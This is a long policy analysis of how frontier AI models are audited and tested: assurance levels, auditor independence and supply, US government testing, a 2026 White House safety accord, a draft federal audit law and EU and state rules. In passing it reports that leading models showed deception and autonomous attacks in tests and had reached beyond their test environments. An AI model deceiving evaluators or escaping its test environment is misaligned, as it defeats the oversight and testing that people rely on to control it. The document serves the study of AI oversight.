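Ordinary software audits are of limited help here. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input to an AI model can produce different outputs, and that auditors often can't inspect how a model reaches an answer as they could with normal code. Suppose one request gets past the filter on 2% of attempts. A tester who tries it once will probably see a refusal and mark it safe. The tester would have to try that one request about 150 times to have a 95% chance of catching the failure.

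Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* describes a joint report in which accounting bodies called the profession ideally positioned to meet demand for AI audits. That seems right for controls and records, but it's a considerable stretch for dangerous capabilities. Desai herself writes that neither assurance professionals nor technical evaluators can automatically assess every part of an AI system. A sensible team would include both, and its report would state who reached which conclusion. Otherwise, an accountant's signature could make a weak biological test look more reliable than it is.

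### Four levels of assurance

An audit by the right people can still be shallow, so Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how much the auditors took on trust. The levels measure how thoroughly a model was examined rather than how safe it is. A model could therefore fail an AAL-4 audit, and a company that advertised an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety would be misusing the scale.

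At AAL-1, auditors examine one system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At the higher levels, they make still fewer assumptions and cover all relevant systems and procedures. An AAL-4 audit is continuous and must rule out any deception by the company that would materially change the conclusion.

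Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet technically or organisationally possible, and considered AAL-1 the best that existing practice had reached. Fortune (2026) similarly compared AAL-1 to the outside testing that AI companies already allowed.

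METR's work inside Anthropic since August has probably gone beyond AAL-1, because it drew on staff interviews and internal data. But it covered a few questions rather than all of the company's important risks, so it looks more like part of an AAL-2 audit than a complete one.

### One claim at each level

A claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how the levels differ. Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's May review of this claim seems closest to AAL-1. The audits in the table are invented, including how long they take and the wording of their conclusions.

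| Level | Access and time | Main evidence | Strongest favourable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Internal documents and written answers, for four weeks | The company's own argument and test results | If the company's information is accurate, the risk is very low. |
| AAL-2 | Raw data, staff interviews and records of how teams use the model, for three months | Samples that the auditor chooses from company records | The company's records support the claim across all its research teams. |
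| AAL-3 | Direct access to the company's systems, for a year | Experiments that the auditor designs and runs | The auditor's own measurements support the claim, with very little taken on trust. |
| AAL-4 | Permanent access, including to records of computing power that the company can't alter | Continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | The claim is true now, and the company couldn't have hidden anything important. |

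In the staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence, none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. An AAL-1 auditor would read the questions and the results. An AAL-2 auditor would read every response and interview some of the employees whom Anthropic hadn't asked. An AAL-3 auditor could give the model a random sample of real research tasks instead of using the survey. An AAL-4 auditor would also have to make sure that Anthropic wasn't running a more capable model elsewhere in the company.

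That last task makes AAL-4 so difficult. Proving that a company has no other models is harder than proving that one exists, because it means accounting for nearly all of the company's computing power. A company could rent chips under another name or describe a large training run as routine testing.

METR found problems without anything like this. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its broad questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

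Limited access is therefore better for rejecting a claim than for confirming one. If a company's written argument doesn't support its conclusion, more access won't fix the argument, although it may turn up better evidence. A favourable AAL-1 report relies on the company having given accurate and complete information. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risks, METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers about the assumptions that mattered most, so readers had to trust both organisations on those points.

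Even a very deep audit goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. The February claim covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so a favourable audit of it would have lapsed for practical purposes as soon as Anthropic started using a stronger one. Brundage and colleagues suggest occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance; extra reviews after a major release or incident; and automatic monitoring of things that change daily.

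### Who would inspect the auditors

Brundage and colleagues list credible oversight of auditors among the conditions for their plan to work. Without it, they warn, auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for the least demanding auditor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. Like the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, a clearinghouse could stop the company being tested from choosing its own evaluator.

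But a body that did all of these jobs would embarrass itself by announcing that an evaluator it had accredited and paid had done poor work. A separate inspector, which US accounting has had since the Enron scandal, would have less reason to stay quiet.

An AI inspector could take a finished audit, read the auditor's notes, check the conflict-of-interest answers against employment records and repeat some of the tests. Within minutes, it would catch the problem Bak-Coleman found in METR's checklist. With six frontier developers and two audits a year at each, there would be only 12 reports a year, so the inspector could examine all of them instead of a sample.

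However, the inspector would need access to the same secrets as the auditor. A developer that can redact an auditor's report could refuse to show the unredacted notes to anyone else, unless a law or the original contract gave the inspector a right to them. This right would probably matter more than the power to impose fines, at least at first, because the inspector would have to find an auditor's mistakes before fining the auditor for them.

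Officials have started to consider who should qualify as an auditor. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on this and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed auditing system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. An approved auditor's certificate could protect a company in this way if the company used it as a defence in court over a harm the audit never covered.

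### The shortage of qualified people

Demand for auditors is growing faster than supply. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. But developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations in the funding study themselves. Others did at most about 166, or just over two per system card, and the same few organisations evaluated several developers' models.

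New organisations are expensive. In January 2026, AVERI was trying to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the work they can't do, and automate whatever they can. For example, an accounting firm could check the records while a biology group tested the model. This would let scarce specialists contribute to more audits, but it wouldn't increase the number of specialists.

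Strict independence rules make the shortage worse. Suppose 100 people can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and 60 of them have worked for a frontier developer in the past four years. Banning all 60 from audits would leave 40 for all developers, regulators and audit firms. A better rule might ban them only from auditing their former employer and make them disclose the rest of their work history. If the 60 came equally from six companies, each developer would have 90 possible auditors instead of 40.

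Some of the missing people may already be doing part of the job. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or users. African researchers often supplied the data and languages and designed the tasks, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power, funding and access to the models. Groups that designed a test without controlling these resources were at most partly independent. Free credits from a developer helped, but the developer could withdraw them.

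AEF-1 doesn't address this problem because it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to do the work. A group in Lahore might have better Urdu speakers than any Forum member and still fail the standard because it can't afford to run the tests twice. Adan and colleagues argue that access has to be lasting and come with control over priorities, methods and publication. A grant covering three years of computing power would probably do more for the Lahore group's independence than more disclosure rules would.

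## Government testing and the White House accord

Non-profit evaluators and audit firms can examine a frontier model only if its developer gives them access. Governments could legally require access, but for now American and British government testers also need the developer's consent.

### What government testers do

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tests frontier models. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

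The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since August 2024, including some of models not yet available to the public. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

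Outsiders can't easily copy the government's classified testing. A private biology group can write hard questions about pathogens, but testing whether a model could correct a mistake in a nuclear weapon design requires knowing the right answer, which is secret. Government scientists with security clearances can write such questions and mark the answers.

CAISI can't stop a release. NIST says the agreements are for "driving voluntary product improvements", so a developer could get a bad result and launch anyway. The public might never find out, since the announcement gives the number of evaluations but none of the findings. CAISI has published detailed results for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that competes with CAISI's American partners.

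The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. The British government founded it in 2023, also under the name AI Safety Institute, and it tests models before release by agreement with developers. It is a research body rather than a regulator, so it can't block a release either, but it publishes some of its findings. Shortly before a White House meeting in August 2026, it warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in tests, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai.

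### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave government testing a larger role. He had postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the original version could make American companies less competitive. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

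Under the order, agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to set a threshold, and a model above it is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30 days before public release, but the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places them before release to the trusted partners. Under the order's wording, if a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, officials could start testing on 30 January, about two months before most people could use it.

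The threshold measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't meet it, although CAISI could still test the model under its own agreements.

Review is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised how much the order still lets companies do. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) highlights what the order builds, including the classified benchmarks and a government-managed review period. A later president or Congress could make that system compulsory without having to build a new one.

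Companies may already have less choice than the order implies. Gao reports that in mid-June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Gao also reports that later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved each partner. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Gao that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk.

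If this account is right, the US government can stop a model's release, but it does so through trade law and informal pressure rather than by publishing failed test results. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic. Without published standards, a company can't tell what it has to fix, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike.

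### The unpublished review framework

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official told Semafor that they finished on time. On 4 August the White House briefed more than ten companies on the framework. According to Gao, officials would share the details only with companies at the meeting, and the framework covered only closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. The government still hadn't published the framework by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

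On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups asked Trump to release the framework. The groups ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They argued that the government was gaining the power to deny or restrict the public's access to important technology, and that Congress couldn't turn the rules into law without seeing them. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar argument about competition and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

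Some secrecy makes sense. If the agency published its hacking tests, developers could train models on the answers, and a company that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. But these reasons don't apply to the review procedure. A start-up deciding whether to volunteer a model would want to know who will handle the weights, how long the review takes and what happens if it disagrees with the result. Publishing these details would help an attacker very little. The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts, so the two sides may disagree less than they appear to.

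### What the accord commits companies to

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the name Trump now prefers for AI). The executives were Greg Brockman (president of OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). Microsoft, which had signed an agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign the accord.

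The accord is two pages long, including one for signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives nearly in full.

| Layer | What each company commits to | What the text leaves open |
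|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, and ensure they don't hack other systems | How dangerous a model must be before the company acts |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team answers to the managers it checks |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | What counts as independent, who pays, and what the public sees |
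| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | What makes a director independent |

The first two layers resemble the first two lines of the Three Lines Model. The accord mentions internal auditors only among those who report to the board committee, so a company could argue that it doesn't need a separate internal audit department.

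The phrase "operating as intended" limits the outside audit because the accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company's target is high enough. If a company intends its biology filter to block 80% of dangerous requests, and an auditor finds that it does, the auditor can truthfully report that the filter works as intended, even though one dangerous request in five still gets through.

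The accord also does not define "independent auditor." A developer could choose an evaluator with no other ties to the industry, or a consulting firm that earns far more from selling the developer other services than from the audit. The accord adopts neither the definition in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard nor the one in the accounting profession's rules.

A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. Breaking a public promise can still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

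The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to put these steps into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord gives boards and journalists a written promise to hold companies to, but a company that ignores it damages only its reputation.

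### The deadlines for December and January

The accord originally had no dates. A White House task force took up the work and adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that runs to about mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies (SpaceX attended for xAI) and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

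The companies have to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, even though an auditor needs criteria to judge a company against. The auditors could use the month to comment on weak drafts, but any who help write the standards will later be judging their own work.

The deadline also gives companies less than a month to find auditors, who are already scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI can probably name evaluators they already work with, but the other companies may have more to do. A company in a hurry could easily hire a large accounting firm that can check records but can't judge whether a model is dangerous.

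Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditing had been done.

### Verification under the draft Great American AI Act

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is the most detailed federal proposal for compulsory audits. This discussion draft of 2 June, by a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives, covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. It hasn't become law. According to Duball, Congress was at an impasse over AI at the end of September and Trump still opposed federal legislation.

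Under the draft, CAISI would license independent verification organisations, and each large developer would have to retain one of its choice within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The developer would have to give the auditor unredacted records and access to staff and systems, subject to narrow limits that protect trade secrets. The auditor would report any significant restriction.

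The auditor would judge whether the company follows its own safety framework and whether that framework is good enough. The White House accord leaves out the second question. Under the draft, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the probability and size of both.

Auditors would find this very hard to apply. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $40 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $2 trillion. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the loss is $60 billion and it fails. No evaluator can currently tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two honest auditors could easily reach opposite conclusions. A company that could choose between them would have an obvious reason to pick the more optimistic one.

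Several provisions would make softening a report riskier for the auditor. CAISI could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. It would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to fall short. A senior person at the auditor's organisation would also have to certify in writing that the report was accurate and free of conflicts of interest.

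But the draft also protects auditors from most lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe after an auditor had approved it, victims could sue the auditor only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, but this much removes a large part of the penalty for carelessness and leaves CAISI's licensing power as the main deterrent.

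A bad finding wouldn't automatically stop a release. The developer would have 30 days after the audit to report what it intended to do, along with the auditor's signed opinion of whether that was enough. Two weeks later it would describe the actions it had taken, "if any". The auditor would have to refer the matter to the attorney general within seven days if it decided that a breach of the audit rules posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

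A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access, hiring no auditor or breaking its own framework. But a company whose framework was too weak might not be fined. The draft requires CAISI to write rules on when companies must take corrective action, so officials could narrow this gap. However, the list of violations that carry fines doesn't clearly include ignoring those rules.

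The public would see little of this because audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. CAISI would publish summaries that combine findings from several audits, but these might not reveal which company had failed. The arrangement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The first audit would be due at the end of the first year, leaving time for about four or five audits per developer.

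### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Its preemption clause exempts rules about models already in use, so it's unclear how much of the existing state laws would remain in force. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. New York's is due to take effect in January 2027.

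| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the auditor | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | Not law | The developer, from organisations CAISI has licensed | A report to CAISI, and fines for some violations |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Usually the developer, though the Commission can appoint its own experts | The developer reassesses the risk, and the Commission can fine it or restrict the model |
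| California's SB 53 | In force | Nobody has to, since the law requires no audit | Nothing automatic, but the state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in effect | Nobody has to | Nothing automatic, but the state can fine violations |

Under the EU's code, developers should have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. There are exceptions for models similar to ones already known to be safe, and for developers that look for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and can't find one. The second exception is sensible in a field with few experts, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering evaluators poor terms.

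Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta declined to in 2025. The EU's AI Act is binding and gives the European Commission much stronger powers than CAISI has. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

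California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply with California's law by disclosing that. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, but the developer hires the auditor.

### The case for and against public auditors

The best argument for government auditors is that they can have powers no private evaluator will ever have. With the right law, an official could demand a document, question a manager under oath or hold back a model. Governments also know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they can't share with a non-profit. And a government scientist doesn't lose a client by writing a harsh report, so F is close to zero in the earlier formula for when a soft report pays.

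CAISI currently has the secret knowledge but not the legal powers. Developers can leave their agreements with CAISI, so it has some of the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them. The UK institute may be in an even weaker position, because most of the developers whose models it tests are American companies that could do without it.

Staffing is another problem for CAISI. The draft Act would authorise $100 million a year for it. That is nearly $17 million for each of six frontier developers if CAISI did nothing else, but the draft gives its director 27 duties, ranging from monitoring foreign competitors to advising on labels for AI-generated content. It also caps the pay of CAISI's technical experts at about the vice-president's salary. That is generous for a civil servant, but an engineer at a developer may own shares worth several times as much.

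Public auditors also answer to politicians. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation affected any test. But companies that give money to a president's allies and are then tested by that president's officials have a relationship with their tester that most people would find unacceptable with a private auditor.

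Political pressure could also make a government too harsh on a company it dislikes. Basu describes Amodei as a hated figure among Trump's supporters. If the restrictions on Anthropic's models rested on sound tests, publishing even a summary of the reasons would have helped the government show that it acted fairly. Keeping the reasons secret also protects officials from criticism if they acted dishonestly.

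The government's own stake in the AI industry's success may be the hardest problem to fix. The June order describes American AI dominance as a policy goal and directs officials to help agencies, hospitals and utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate. An official who reports that a leading American model is unsafe might therefore delay a tool that other officials want, while a Chinese competitor catches up. Having several governments test the same model would reduce this bias somewhat, since Britain and the EU have less to gain from the success of any one American company.

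A tester's independence from politicians also matters little if nobody can act on its findings. The draft Act would prevent governments from using information that a company shares with CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerns. Companies would probably share more as a result. But the clause seems to conflict with CAISI's duty, elsewhere in the draft, to refer audit findings for enforcement, and Congress would have to settle which takes priority.
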